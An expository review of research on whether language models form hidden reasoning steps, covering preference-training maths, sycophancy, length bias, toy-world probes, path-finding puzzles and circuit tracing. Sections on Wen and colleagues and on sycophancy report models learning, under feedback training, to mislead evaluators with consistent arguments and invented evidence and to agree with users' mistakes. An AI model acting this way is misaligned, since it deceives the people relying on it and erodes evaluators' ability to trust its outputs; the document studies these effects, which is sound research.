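Suppose a quarter of the starting model's answers open with "First", and 60 per cent of those are careful, compared with 1 in 15 of the others, so 20 per cent of all answers are careful. At the optimum, the share of answers that open with "First" rises from 25 to 53 per cent, even though the model has not yet written anything careful when it writes that word.

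Getting this right on unfamiliar prompts requires information about where an answer is heading. Prediction already favours preparing for what a human writer will say, but here the model prepares for its own output, which is closer to planning. The model could instead learn a shallow rule, such as "Open with 'First' more often", which would be enough in this example.

Real training departs from the formula in other ways too. The formula treats each prompt separately, but a network uses the same weights for all of them, so an adjustment that improves one answer changes the computation behind others. Korbak and colleagues add that the network may be unable to produce the ideal posterior with any setting of its weights. Developers also stop before reaching the optimum, and *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that the explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping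 once the model has moved a set distance. What happens inside the network therefore has to be measured. In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) found that six preference-training methods changed internal representations differently.

### How feedback could favour thought

A plausible hypothesis is that human feedback makes hidden steps more useful. People tend to choose answers that are consistent, suit the purpose of the question and contain no errors that they notice. If someone asks for a three-day trip costing no more than £300, a rater who adds up the prices will reject a plan that comes to £340. A model can avoid going over budget by keeping track of the total as it writes, or by checking each possible next item against the money left.

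Human feedback could similarly reward modelling the reader. A parent asking "Why is the sky blue?" on behalf of a small child needs a different answer from a physics student. Next-token prediction already rewards inferring who wrote the text so far, and feedback also rewards using that inference to decide what to explain. If one mechanism for checking or for modelling readers helped with many kinds of request, training on all of those requests would strengthen it.

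In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), people rated two answers from the same model, and relevance and coherence were both associated with higher ratings. This is some evidence that raters reward the right qualities, but it doesn't show how a model gets high ratings. The model might use a separate trick for each kind of request, such as using short words whenever the question is short.

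### The judge sees the answer, not the computation

A reward *r*(*x*, *y*) depends only on the prompt and the text of the answer. If one model works out the trip's cost and another writes the same plan from a stored pattern, they get the same reward. Next-token prediction has this weakness too, but there the model can't change the text it is scored on. In feedback training the model writes that text, so it can learn to exploit any mistake the judge makes regularly. If raters never add up the prices, a confident "Total: £298" under a £340 plan scores as well as a plan that really costs £298.

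Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary feedback training leads models to mislead real people. In one task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. They trained one version with a reward model based on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare models, and another with a reward model based on judgements of this task. In a second task, a model wrote programs. They rewarded it for passing the two simplest tests, to imitate human evaluators, who mostly tried a few easy cases.

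Thirty-five evaluators then had three minutes to judge each answer about a passage, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. They didn't know whether the output came from a model before or after feedback training, and they were paid more for correct judgments. After feedback training, their approval rose in all three set-ups, while the models' correctness barely improved.

| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted |
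|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Passages, judgements of this task | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Before feedback training, a model defending a wrong answer might start by arguing for A and end by arguing for B, which made the error easy to catch. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. The hypothesis about thought would predict this rise in consistency, but here the model was consistent in defending wrong answers. To keep arguing for one side over several paragraphs, a model may well need some internal record of which side that is. Such a record could be a genuine hidden step and still have nothing to do with working out which answer is right.

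When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness, the model became more accurate and its errors misled people far less often. This suggests that the problem came from the judge rather than the training method. They also tested a probe that had been very good at detecting bad behaviour in a model deliberately trained to misbehave. It did little better than chance here, but one failed probe doesn't show that the models lacked any internal sign of the error. The experiment used small models from 2023 and hurried evaluators, so the size of the effect may differ in current systems.

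### Agreement with the user

Raters may also reward an answer for agreeing with the person who asked. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analysed 15,000 pairs of answers from a public collection of human preferences. They used GPT-4 to label how the answers in each pair differed on 23 features, then used a statistical model to predict from these labels which answer people had chosen. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen, and no single feature changed that probability by more than about six percentage points.

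They then tested the reward model used to train Claude 2 on 266 misconceptions. This reward model had learned from both human and AI judgements, and it scored a persuasive answer endorsing the mistake above a bare correction 95 per cent of the time. Corrections that explained the mistake did much better, but on the hardest misconceptions they still scored lower than the persuasive answer 45 per cent of the time. These figures are close to a worst case, because the researchers had picked each persuasive answer as the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts.

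During Claude 2's feedback training, some kinds of flattery increased. But the model was already flattering users when that training began, which suggests that prediction and example answers contributed. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, connect this to the reweighting formula. Replace "careful" in the worked case with "agrees with the user's mistake", and agreement rises from 20 to 65 per cent. For any behaviour that an answer either shows or doesn't, they prove that

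change = *p*(1 − *p*)(*m*<sub>1</sub> − *m*<sub>0</sub>)/*Z*

where *p* is how often the starting model shows the behaviour, *m*<sub>1</sub> is the average of exp(*r*/β) among answers that show it, and *m*<sub>0</sub> is the average among those that don't. With the numbers above, the change is 0.2 × 0.8 × (7.39 − 1)/2.28, or 45 points. If the starting model never agrees with the mistake, *p* is zero and there is nothing to amplify.

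Shapira and colleagues took a set of questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's own, and generated 64 answers to each that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. Public reward models favoured correction on most prompts, but gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent. Picking the highest-scoring of several new answers increased agreement on those prompts and reduced it on the rest. More optimisation would therefore make a model worse on the prompts where the reward favours agreement.

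*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) weakens the claim that people simply like to be flattered, because much of the preference it found for agreeable answers came from cases where the user was right. The paper examined three collections of human choices, including the one Sharma and colleagues had used, and separated agreement with valid claims from agreement with claims that needed correcting. In Sharma's collection, people preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5 per cent of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9 per cent, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, which drew on annotators in five countries.

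There are large exceptions, though. For mistaken moral or interpersonal claims, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment, so what the feedback teaches a model depends heavily on who is choosing and what they were asked to do. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also warn that choices made for good reasons can teach a bad rule. If users are usually right in the training data, "agree with the user" predicts the reward nearly as well as "agree when the user is right". This is the mimicry problem again, since agreeing takes less computation than checking the claim. The researchers didn't train a model on the choices they examined, so they didn't measure how often a model learns that rule.

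### Longer answers

A long answer can look as if more thought went into it. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, length was more strongly associated with people's ratings than any other feature measured. Answers one standard deviation longer scored 5.56 points higher, compared with 1.93 points for a similar increase in lists and headings. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found a consistent but modest bias towards length, and length alone could not separate chosen answers from rejected ones.

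Rewarding longer answers is sometimes reasonable. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out that people often want detail, which takes space. A fair test of length bias therefore has to compare answers that are equally correct. *One Bias After Another* (2026) does this with short and long versions of the same correct solutions to school mathematics problems. An older reward model gave the long versions higher scores, while some state-of-the-art models overcorrected and gave them lower scores.

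Correcting a bias in a reward model can create other problems. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports earlier work in which two methods of weakening the link between reward and length made reward models less accurate overall. It also argues that fixing one bias shifts training pressure to others, because reward models rely on several surface features that tend to occur together. For example, a language model that can no longer increase its reward by writing more might do so by sounding more certain.

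### Would a different judge solve the problem?

Shapira and colleagues suggest that replacing human choices with explicit rules or AI judges could avoid inheriting raters' biases, but AI judges also tend to favor longer answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which had models grade medical answers, found that doubling an answer's length was associated with a gain of 1.31 places in the ranking on one set of questions, even after controlling for which model wrote the answer.

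Written principles can also introduce bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked an AI model to write grading instructions for 20 attractive values, such as empathy and social harmony, without mentioning flattery. The instructions for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained copies of a small language model, some with instructions that emphasised a value and others with instructions that favoured its opposite. On average, the copies trained to emphasise a value agreed inappropriately with 39.9 per cent of test messages, compared with 36.9 per cent for those trained to favour its opposite.

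The three-point difference is small, and the researchers had chosen values likely to produce it. With 20 randomly chosen values, the differences went in both directions. A well-meant written principle can therefore encourage flattery by accident, though this isn't inevitable. Such principles can also reduce flattery. When Sharma and colleagues gave Claude 2's reward model an explicit request for truthful answers, it selected less flattering ones, but it still fell well short of an ideal judge that always preferred the truth.

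Another proposal is to grade each written step instead of the whole answer. For the trip plan, the grader would check every price and then the sum, which would make a false total much harder to hide. Wen and colleagues asked their evaluators only whether the whole output was correct, and they leave open whether evaluators who gave more detailed feedback would be harder to fool. But even a perfect grader of steps would see only the text, and the steps a model writes down may not be the ones it used.

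## Experiments on small models trained in worlds with known rules

A low loss or a high rating doesn't show how a model got its answer, so researchers have to examine the model's internal activity. This is hard with ordinary text because nobody knows exactly what hidden conditions produced a newspaper article, or what an ideal reader should believe halfway through it. Many researchers therefore train small transformers on artificial data generated by rules they write themselves. They can then calculate the correct hidden state after every token and compare the model's internal activity with it. They also control which cases the model sees in training, which makes it easier to tell whether it learned a general method or memorised answers. The drawback is that a world with three hidden states and three letters is much simpler than English.

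### A fractal in the residual stream

Belief states are the probabilities that an ideal predictor assigns to the hidden conditions behind a text. They let researchers predict precisely what should be inside a small model trained on a source with known rules. Shai and colleagues tested this prediction using a source with three hidden states, A, B and C. At each step, the source has a 90 per cent chance of staying in its current state and a 5 per cent chance of moving to each of the others. It then outputs a letter, which has an 85 per cent chance of matching the new state and a 7.5 per cent chance of being each of the other two letters.

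A reader who sees only the letters can never be certain of the state. At the start, all three states are equally likely. After an "A", the ideal belief is 85 per cent for state A and 7.5 per cent for each of the others. If a "B" comes next, it becomes 36 per cent for A, 59 per cent for B and 5 per cent for C.

Three probabilities that add up to 1 can be drawn as a point in a triangle, where each corner stands for certainty about one state. Each letter moves the point by an amount that depends on its current position. Plotting the belief after every possible string of letters produces a fractal, a pattern that contains smaller copies of itself, because the same three moves apply over and over. A model would be very unlikely to match such an intricate shape by accident.

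The transformer had four layers and read up to ten letters at a time. Shai and colleagues trained it only to predict the next letter, then took its final vector *a* (64 numbers) for every possible string and looked for the matrix *W* and vector *c* that came closest to satisfying

*b* ≈ *W a* + *c*

where *b* is the ideal belief. This is a very simple probe, since it can stretch, rotate or flatten the model's activity but can't bend it. The fractal was there, lying on a flat plane within the 64 dimensions, with a mean squared error of about 0.0004.

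A flexible enough fit can find almost any shape in 64 dimensions, so the controls matter. A probe fitted to a fifth of the data also worked on the other four-fifths. When the researchers shuffled the beliefs among the strings, the fitted points all collapsed into the middle of the triangle. The pattern emerged gradually during training and matched the theory better as the loss fell.

### Is it more than good prediction?

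As with the coins, a good objection to this result is that the belief can be calculated from the prediction. The probability that the next letter is "A" is always 0.114 + 0.659 × (the probability of state A), and the same formula holds for the other letters. So the correct predictions form the same fractal, only smaller, and finding the fractal just before the output might show only that the model predicts well.

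The objection is much weaker against a second source, which outputs two random digits, each 0 or 1, followed by a third that is 1 if the two differ and 0 if they match, and then repeats. The reader doesn't know where in the cycle the text began. An ideal reader can be in 36 belief states, many of which lead to the same prediction for the next digit. Shai and colleagues measured how far apart the model's internal states were for each pair of beliefs. Differences between the ideal beliefs accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in those distances, while differences between the next-digit predictions accounted for only 31 per cent. The model had kept distinctions that it didn't need for its next prediction but would need later, as the theory predicts.

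The researchers found those distinctions only when they joined the vectors from all the layers, and not in the last layer or any other single layer. This makes sense because the last layer only has to produce the next prediction and can drop everything else, while later positions can still read what earlier layers computed. Probing one layer of a large model and finding nothing therefore doesn't show that the information is missing from the model.

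Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-set weights that predicts the digit source perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly, so perfect prediction doesn't require a pattern that a linear probe can find. The linear pattern therefore reflects what training tends to find, and nobody could have deduced it from the low loss alone. But the experiment covers only the read-out test. Shai and colleagues say they did not test whether the model uses these representations to update its beliefs, and they did not change the activity to see whether the predictions changed.

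### How attention gets close to the right belief

Exact updating is a sequence, in which each belief comes from the one before. Attention doesn't work like that, since it collects information from all earlier positions at once. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out how a one-layer transformer copes with this on the three-letter source. They found that its attention step adds up separate corrections:

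approximate belief = starting belief + sum over all tokens so far of (belief given that token alone − starting belief)

The correction from each token ignores all the others, and it shrinks by a constant factor with every step into the past.

One version of the source moves to each of the other states with probability 0.15, and its letters match its state 60 per cent of the time. The approximation goes as follows after the letters "A" and then "B".

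1. **Start:** each state has a probability of 0.333.
2. **Correct for the "B":** add 0.267 to B and subtract 0.133 from each of the others.
3. **Correct for the "A":** it is one step old, so its correction is 0.55 times as large. Add 0.147 to A and subtract 0.073 from each of the others.

The result is 35 per cent for A, 53 per cent for B and 13 per cent for C, while the exact answer is 32, 51 and 17. After the attention step, the model's activity formed a fractal that matched this approximation and looked quite different from the belief fractal. The MLP then transformed the approximate pattern into the correct one.

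The formula also gives exact predictions about the model's weights, including how strongly each position should attend to each earlier one, and most of these closely matched what Piotrowski and colleagues measured. The best test came from a version of the source that usually leaves its current state. There, an "A" makes state A less likely one step later and more likely two steps later, so the corrections have to alternate between negative and positive. A single attention head (one of the parallel units that make up an attention step) can't alternate signs this way, because attention weights are never negative. Models with one head learned an incomplete pattern and predicted less well. When the researchers added a second head, one head supplied the positive corrections and the other the negative ones.

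This is a real hidden step, in which attention computes a rough belief and the MLP refines it. The step is specific to this kind of source. In the source with two random digits and a third that depends on them, neither random digit alone gives any information about the third, so adding up a separate correction for each token would not help predict it. A model trained on that source must combine tokens in some other way.

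### A board that the model never sees

Board games have a richer hidden state that researchers still know exactly. In Othello, two players place discs on a board and flip each other's discs. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer on lists of Othello moves, without showing it a board or telling it the rules. Using probes, they could read the contents of each square from the model's activity. They then changed that activity to encode a different position, and the model's predicted moves changed to ones that were legal in the new position. This result passes the causal test, which Shai and colleagues did not settle for their own models.

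Li's group needed fairly complicated probes because it used the labels "black" and "white". In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues showed that a linear probe works if the labels are "mine" and "theirs", from the point of view of the player about to move.

Shai and colleagues point out that their theory explains the Othello result. The position on the board determines which sequences of moves can follow, so board positions are the belief states of the game. But giving every possible position its own direction would take far more dimensions than the residual stream has. If a model represents beliefs about the board, it has to compress them, and the theory doesn't yet predict how.

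Later researchers analyzed the internals of an Othello model and reported that it worked out the board using many local rules, each covering a small pattern of moves or squares, with no sign of one compact procedure. Othello therefore doesn't fully support either side. The model has a board representation that controls its moves, which we wouldn't expect from pure mimicry. But if it builds that representation from a collection of local rules, it could fail in positions those rules don't cover, and a high score on ordinary games wouldn't reveal this.

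### Good routes from a bad map

Keyon Vafa and colleagues found this kind of failure in 2024. They trained transformers on directions for taxi journeys in New York, and the models became very good at producing valid turns. But when the researchers reconstructed a street map from the models' outputs, it included streets that don't exist. The models also broke down when forced to take detours.

A model can have a low loss on typical journeys and still have a very poor map. If all the journeys in training go more or less directly to their destinations, mistakes about streets that nobody takes don't raise the loss. They matter only once something pushes the model off its usual route, and it has had little practice at recovering.

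In 2025, Vafa and colleagues found a similar gap in physics. A transformer they trained on planetary orbits predicted the planets' positions accurately. But when they adapted it to predict the forces on the planets, its predictions didn't follow Newton's law of gravity, and the rules they recovered from its outputs made little physical sense. Teoh and colleagues cite both of Vafa's studies as evidence of incoherent world structure. The orbit result closely resembles their example of Ptolemy, whose system also got positions right for the wrong reasons.

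None of this contradicts the belief-state results. Shai and colleagues used every possible string of letters from a tiny source, so their model met no unfamiliar inputs. The taxi and orbit models had far more to learn, and their training examples covered less of it.

### A path-finding puzzle with one hard step

Sometimes a model fails even on new cases of exactly the kind it trained on. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, designed a puzzle to show this, which is the one that Hu and colleagues later analysed. Several arms lead out from a central point, and the model has to list the points on the arm that ends at a given goal. Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, gives an example with these links, in shuffled order:

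4→5, 8→2, 1→3, 10→6, 4→9, 2→7, 5→10, 9→1, 4→8

The path from 4 to 7 is 4, 8, 2, 7. Only the first move is difficult, because 4 also leads to 5 and 9, and the links from 4 don't show where each arm ends. But the puzzle is easy to solve backwards, because the only link into 7 comes from 2, the only link into 2 from 8, and the only link into 8 from 4.

In training, a model is given the correct earlier tokens when it predicts each token of the answer. So it already has the 8 when it predicts the 2. It can find the link that starts at 8 and copy the other end, then do the same to get from 2 to 7. It doesn't need the goal for either step. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's unintended cues.

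Because of the shortcut, the model can learn to trace the arm only from predicting the first move, which provides a very poor training signal. Tracing back from the goal takes several operations in a row, and if one of them is wrong, the model does no better than guessing. With three steps and ten candidate operations for each, there are 1,000 combinations, and getting only two of the three operations right doesn't lower the loss. Bachmann and Nagarajan show that, under certain assumptions, the search time grows exponentially with the number of steps. However, they note that a model that tends to repeat the same operation, which is all this puzzle needs, would have only ten possibilities to try.

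They trained two transformers and a Mamba model, which has a different architecture, on 200,000 of these maps. On new maps with up to ten arms, all three did about as well as picking an arm at random. When they supplied a random first move, the models followed that arm to its end more than 95 per cent of the time, whether or not it led to the goal.

Changing the training greatly changed the results. These are the percentages of new maps that GPT-2 Large, a transformer already trained on ordinary text, got right after different kinds of training. Each arm has five points, including the start.

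| Training | 2 arms | 5 arms | 10 arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary next-token prediction | 48.9 | 19.4 | 10.3 |
| First move only | 50.2 | 18.9 | 10.4 |
| Whole path, with earlier answer tokens hidden | 99.9 | 99.0 | 97.8 |
| Path written from goal to start | 99.9 | 99.6 | 99.8 |

The model could represent a solution, since it solved the puzzle whenever it could write the path backwards. It also failed to learn the first move when trained on that move alone, which means the shortcut interferes indirectly, by letting the model predict the other tokens without learning from them how the arm fits together.

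When the earlier answer tokens are hidden, the model can't use the shortcut and has to predict the whole path from the map. It learned the later points on the path first, as a model working back from the goal would. To output the 8, it presumably has to work out the rest of the path without writing any of it, which would be a small hidden plan. But the method was unreliable. GPT-2 Large scored zero on maps with twenty arms or with twenty points per arm. Of the two models that hadn't trained on text, one solved only the easiest maps and the other solved none.

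### How much of the blame belongs to next-token prediction?

Bachmann and Nagarajan suggest other tasks could fail the same way. A novel might show a betrayal, then explain it, then use the explanation to resolve the plot. The novelist had to think of the explanation before writing the betrayal, but a model in training can learn to predict the resolution from the text before it. They expect such a model to write arbitrary twists and then force them to make sense. They present this as a conjecture and say it is unclear whether the failure extends to ordinary text.

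Frydenlund found that the failure depends a lot on how the puzzle is laid out. In small transformers trained on two million maps, ordinary next-token prediction again failed when the links were shuffled. When Frydenlund kept the links of each arm together and in order, all eleven attempts succeeded on maps with two arms, but only one of eleven succeeded on maps with five. With the links still in order, putting the question before the map made every attempt succeed on maps with up to five arms. Putting the question first didn't help when the links were shuffled.

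So a model can learn a version of the task through next-token prediction, but that version is much easier. When all arms have the same length and their links are in order, the first move is always the same distance before the goal in the list. A model could find the goal and count back without tracing a path. Frydenlund admits that this setting is unsatisfying because it gives the model so much extra structure. Showing the model the same map with different goals is a more interesting remedy because it makes the goal matter, and it improved results across several types of model.

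### Predicting more than one token

A more practical remedy is to have the model predict further ahead during training. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, added output layers so that at each position the model predicted the next token and one or more tokens after it. They tested the model using only its next-token output. On maps with two arms of five points, predicting one extra token raised accuracy to 100 per cent with half a million training examples. With ordinary training, accuracy stayed at 50 per cent however much data they used.

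To test whether predicting several tokens helps only by removing the shortcut, Huang and colleagues replaced the arms with a tree that branches at every point, so the model can never work out the next move just from seeing the last correct one. Ordinary next-token prediction did start to learn this task, and it improved with more data and larger models, which supports Bachmann and Nagarajan's explanation. But predicting several tokens still did better in most settings, especially with little data or small models, so it must also help in some other way.

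Huang and colleagues traced the extra help in a simplified two-layer transformer, using a map with one point between the start and each end. In the question, the goal comes just before the start. The solution takes two steps.

1. **Layer 1 copies the previous token into each position.** The last position now holds the goal. In the list of links, the position of the goal now holds the point that leads to it.
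2. **Layer 2 matches the goal with its place in the list.** It then reads off the point stored there, which is the correct first move.

The model can represent this solution, but ordinary training doesn't find it. Layer 2 starts out averaging over every position, so the error from predicting the next token pushes layer 1 to attend to anywhere in the map the answer might be. Huang and colleagues prove that this makes layer 1 attend less to the previous token. The extra prediction fixes this, because its target is the goal, which is always the previous token, and its error goes straight to layer 1. Once layer 1 has learned to copy, layer 2's task is much simpler.

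The proof covers only this tiny case, though a standard eight-layer model showed similar attention patterns on maps with five arms. On harder problems, the benefit of predicting several tokens at once varied widely. Accuracy at finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of logical conditions rose from 10 per cent with ordinary training to 87 per cent when the model predicted seven tokens at a time. Accuracy at combining given numbers to reach a target rose only from 60 to 65 per cent.

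"It only predicts the next token" is also an inaccurate description of some current models, such as DeepSeek-V3, a large language model trained with a version of multi-token prediction. Still, most of the theory behind belief states applies to both kinds of training. As Shai and colleagues note, a perfect predictor of several tokens needs the same beliefs as a perfect predictor of one. The kind of training affects how easily a real, imperfect model learns them.

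### Do models prepare for later tokens on purpose?

An internal state that helps predict a later token might have formed only because it helps predict the next one. In 2024, Wilson Wu, John Morris and Lionel Levine tried to distinguish this from real preparation, where training favors a state because it helps with later tokens. They used a training method, later borrowed by Rofin and colleagues, that stops errors at later tokens from adjusting earlier computation. If ordinary training produces real preparation, models trained with this method should perform worse.

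Models trained on an artificial task that required preparing for later tokens showed clear evidence of doing so. In small models of ordinary language, most of the useful information about later tokens seemed to be a by-product of predicting the next one, although preparation became more important as the models grew. This suggests that small models may not need to prepare much to predict ordinary text.

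### Combining facts that never appeared together

With long training, transformers can sometimes learn to combine memorised facts in multi-step inferences. In 2024, Boshi Wang and colleagues trained transformers on invented facts and some of the conclusions that follow from pairs of them. For example, if Ann's boss is Bob, and Bob lives in Paris, then Ann's boss lives in Paris. The models first memorised the training data. Much later, they began to reach correct conclusions they had never seen, without writing out the middle step. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

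However, the models failed to combine facts that had appeared in training only on their own, never as part of a conclusion. The fixed order of a transformer's layers helps explain why. To work out where Ann's boss lives, an early layer has to find that her boss is Bob, and a later layer then has to find where Bob lives. If the fact about where Bob lives is stored only in the early layers, the later layer can't use it. Training favours storing that fact in the later layers too only if it also appears as the second step of some conclusion. In a different task, the model compared two things by a property such as age. It could look up both at the same time, and it did generalise to facts it had seen only on their own.

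In 2023, Ben Prystawski, Michael Li and Noah Goodman trained transformers on artificial worlds in which only closely connected things appeared together. For example, a model might see smoke with fire, and fire with lightning, but never smoke with lightning. When they tested a model on a pair that had never appeared together, its estimate was more accurate if it first generated the things in between. This advantage depended on the training data showing only closely connected things together. The result explains why next-token prediction could make written reasoning useful even before any training on human feedback, but it isn't evidence that the model does the same steps without writing them out.

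### What separates success from failure

*From Next Token Prediction to (STRIPS) World Models* (Núñez-Molina, Gómez and Geffner, 2025) combines several of these conditions in a study of planning. It uses STRIPS, a standard way of describing planning problems. In STRIPS, a state is a list of things that are true, and each action has conditions that must hold before it and effects that change the list. For example, the action "open the door" might have the condition that the door is unlocked and the effect that the door is open.

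The transformers saw only sequences of actions, generated at random, with information about whether each action was possible. They never saw the states. To judge whether someone can open the door, a model has to find the most recent action that locked or unlocked it, and ignore everything before that. Ordinary attention spreads its weight over all the relevant actions. The researchers replaced it with "stick-breaking" attention, which serves the most recent one first:

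weight on an earlier action = its score × the product of (1 − score) over all actions since then

If two relevant actions both have a score of 0.9, the more recent one gets a weight of 0.9 and the older one gets 0.09.

A standard transformer with this change learned the training data almost perfectly and generalised well to new sequences. Standard transformers without it failed on long sequences. A third design, with the structure of STRIPS built in, also worked, but it was harder to train and needed more data. Núñez-Molina and colleagues then extracted explicit rules from trained models and gave them to ordinary planning programs. The programs could use these rules to solve problems with starting points and goals that the models had never encountered. This is much more demanding than producing plausible next actions, and they say the representations in Vafa's 2024 study weren't good enough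 for this sort of use.

They found that rules extracted from a transformer trained on short sequences also worked on long ones, even though standard transformers without stick-breaking attention didn't. So a model that fails on longer problems may still have learned the rules but have no reliable way of applying them over a long stretch.

The data probably mattered as much as the attention. Random sequences take a model into states that purposeful ones would avoid, and examples of impossible actions help it learn what the rules forbid. A taxi model trained on sensible journeys sees far fewer unusual states and impossible actions. Most written text is more like the taxi journeys, because people usually write things that make sense and rarely label what would have been impossible. Feedback training supplies some bad examples, but usually without marking the step that went wrong.

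Varied examples aren't enough to teach a model the hidden step if it can predict most of the answer without it. The path-finding maps were also random, yet ordinary training failed on them because the shortcut predicted every token except the first. But in the belief-state experiments, no simpler method predicted the data as well, so reaching the lowest loss meant learning the right internal structure. Wang's experiments show that even then, a model may need training in combining its knowledge in the order in which its layers run. Ordinary text contains all of these situations, often on the same page, so a large language model could easily have learned a proper method for one kind of problem and a shortcut for another.

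## Tracing hidden steps and plans inside trained language models

When a small model is trained on artificial rules, researchers can calculate the correct hidden state and look for it in the model. They can't calculate it for a commercial model, so they take one of the model's answers and work backwards to find what produced it. In March 2025 the AI company Anthropic published a method for doing this and applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports the findings.

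### How to trace one answer

Single neurons are hard to interpret because most of them respond to several unrelated things. A model seems to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them. Ameisen and colleagues therefore train a second network to imitate the outputs of the model's MLPs using a much larger set of units, called features. The training penalises both errors in the imitation and having many features active at once. For Haiku they used 30 million features, of which about 235 were active at an average token. With so few active, people can often label a feature by reading the passages that activate it. One might respond to Texas, and another to text in which the next word is probably a capital city.

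The next step is to estimate which features drive which. For a given prompt, the researchers hold the model's attention pattern fixed, which turns the influences on a feature into a simple sum:

input to a feature = sum over earlier features of (activity × connection weight) + contributions from the prompt's tokens and from errors in the imitation

Suppose a feature that promotes the word "Austin" has a connection weight of 1.5 from a Texas feature and 0.5 from a capital-city feature. If the Texas feature has an activity of 2 and the capital-city feature has an activity of 4, they contribute 1.5 × 2 = 3 and 0.5 × 4 = 2. Repeating this for every active feature gives a diagram called an attribution graph, which can have millions of links even for a short prompt. A program then removes the weak parts, which typically leaves a tenth of the features and reduces the behaviour explained by about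 20 per cent. Finally, people group features with similar roles by hand.

The diagram describes the imitation, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, the researchers suppress or boost a group of features in the original model and check whether the output changes as the diagram predicts. Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels and groups before measuring the effects, which is good practice. But some of the checks are weaker than they look, because the researchers hold part of the network at preset values while they make a change, so some effects on other features match the diagram automatically. Lindsey and colleagues therefore put most weight on changes in the model's output. Ameisen and colleagues also say they usually tried the change over several ranges of layers and used the range with the largest effect.

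### What the diagram leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published cases come from that quarter. They call these cases existence proofs, meaning that the cases show a mechanism occurs somewhere in the model but not that it is common.

The diagram shows what information attention moved, but not why the model attended to the place it came from, and this is the biggest omission. When Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku what year the Second World War ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, it correctly answered B. The diagram traced the answer back to the letter B in the prompt, but did not show how the model had recognised 1945 as the right year.

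The imitation is also imperfect. Its error on Haiku was about 22 per cent by the researchers' normalised measure, and the diagram can only mark the missing activity as unexplained. The diagram also leaves out inactive features, although an answer can depend on a feature being inactive. For instance, Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, and familiar names suppress them.

In a broader check, the diagrams' estimates of how strongly one feature affects another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effects of removing features from the real model. The estimates were reasonably good one layer after a change but much worse many layers later, so a short link in a diagram is more reliable than a long chain. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind have since replicated and extended the method.

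### Austin by way of Texas

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could do this by retrieving that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin, or by using a stored link between Dallas and Austin.

Lindsey and colleagues found both a direct path from Dallas to Austin and an indirect one. In the indirect path, Dallas features activated Texas features, the word "capital" activated features for naming a capital, and these two sets of features together promoted "Austin".

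Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly changed the capital-naming features, and the model named the capitals of other states. Suppressing the capital-naming features led the model to complete the sentence with something that wasn't a capital. The best test replaced the Texas features in the Dallas question with the features that stood for California when the model was given the same question about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento".

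The prompt still mentioned Dallas, so a stored link from Dallas to Austin can't explain that answer. Later computation must have used the state, whichever one it was. This is a proper causal test because the new content exactly predicts the new answer. However, some swaps involving places that aren't American states needed a stronger intervention to work, which suggests that the mechanism doesn't work the same way for every kind of territory.

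Other experiments show that some internal features work across languages. Lindsey and colleagues asked a model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and found that the three prompts shared much of their processing. Of the 27 features in the groups they labelled multilingual, 20 were active in all three. When they replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym of "small" in the right language each time. The experiment shows that the languages share machinery, but it is a poor guide to how that machinery normally runs, because the researchers had to raise the synonym features to about six times their activity in the original prompt.

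### When the second fact comes too late

The Dallas question shows that a model can combine two facts without writing out the middle step, but not how often it does so. Lindsey and colleagues note that earlier research found explicit two-step recall only in some cases, and that it didn't fully explain the behaviour.

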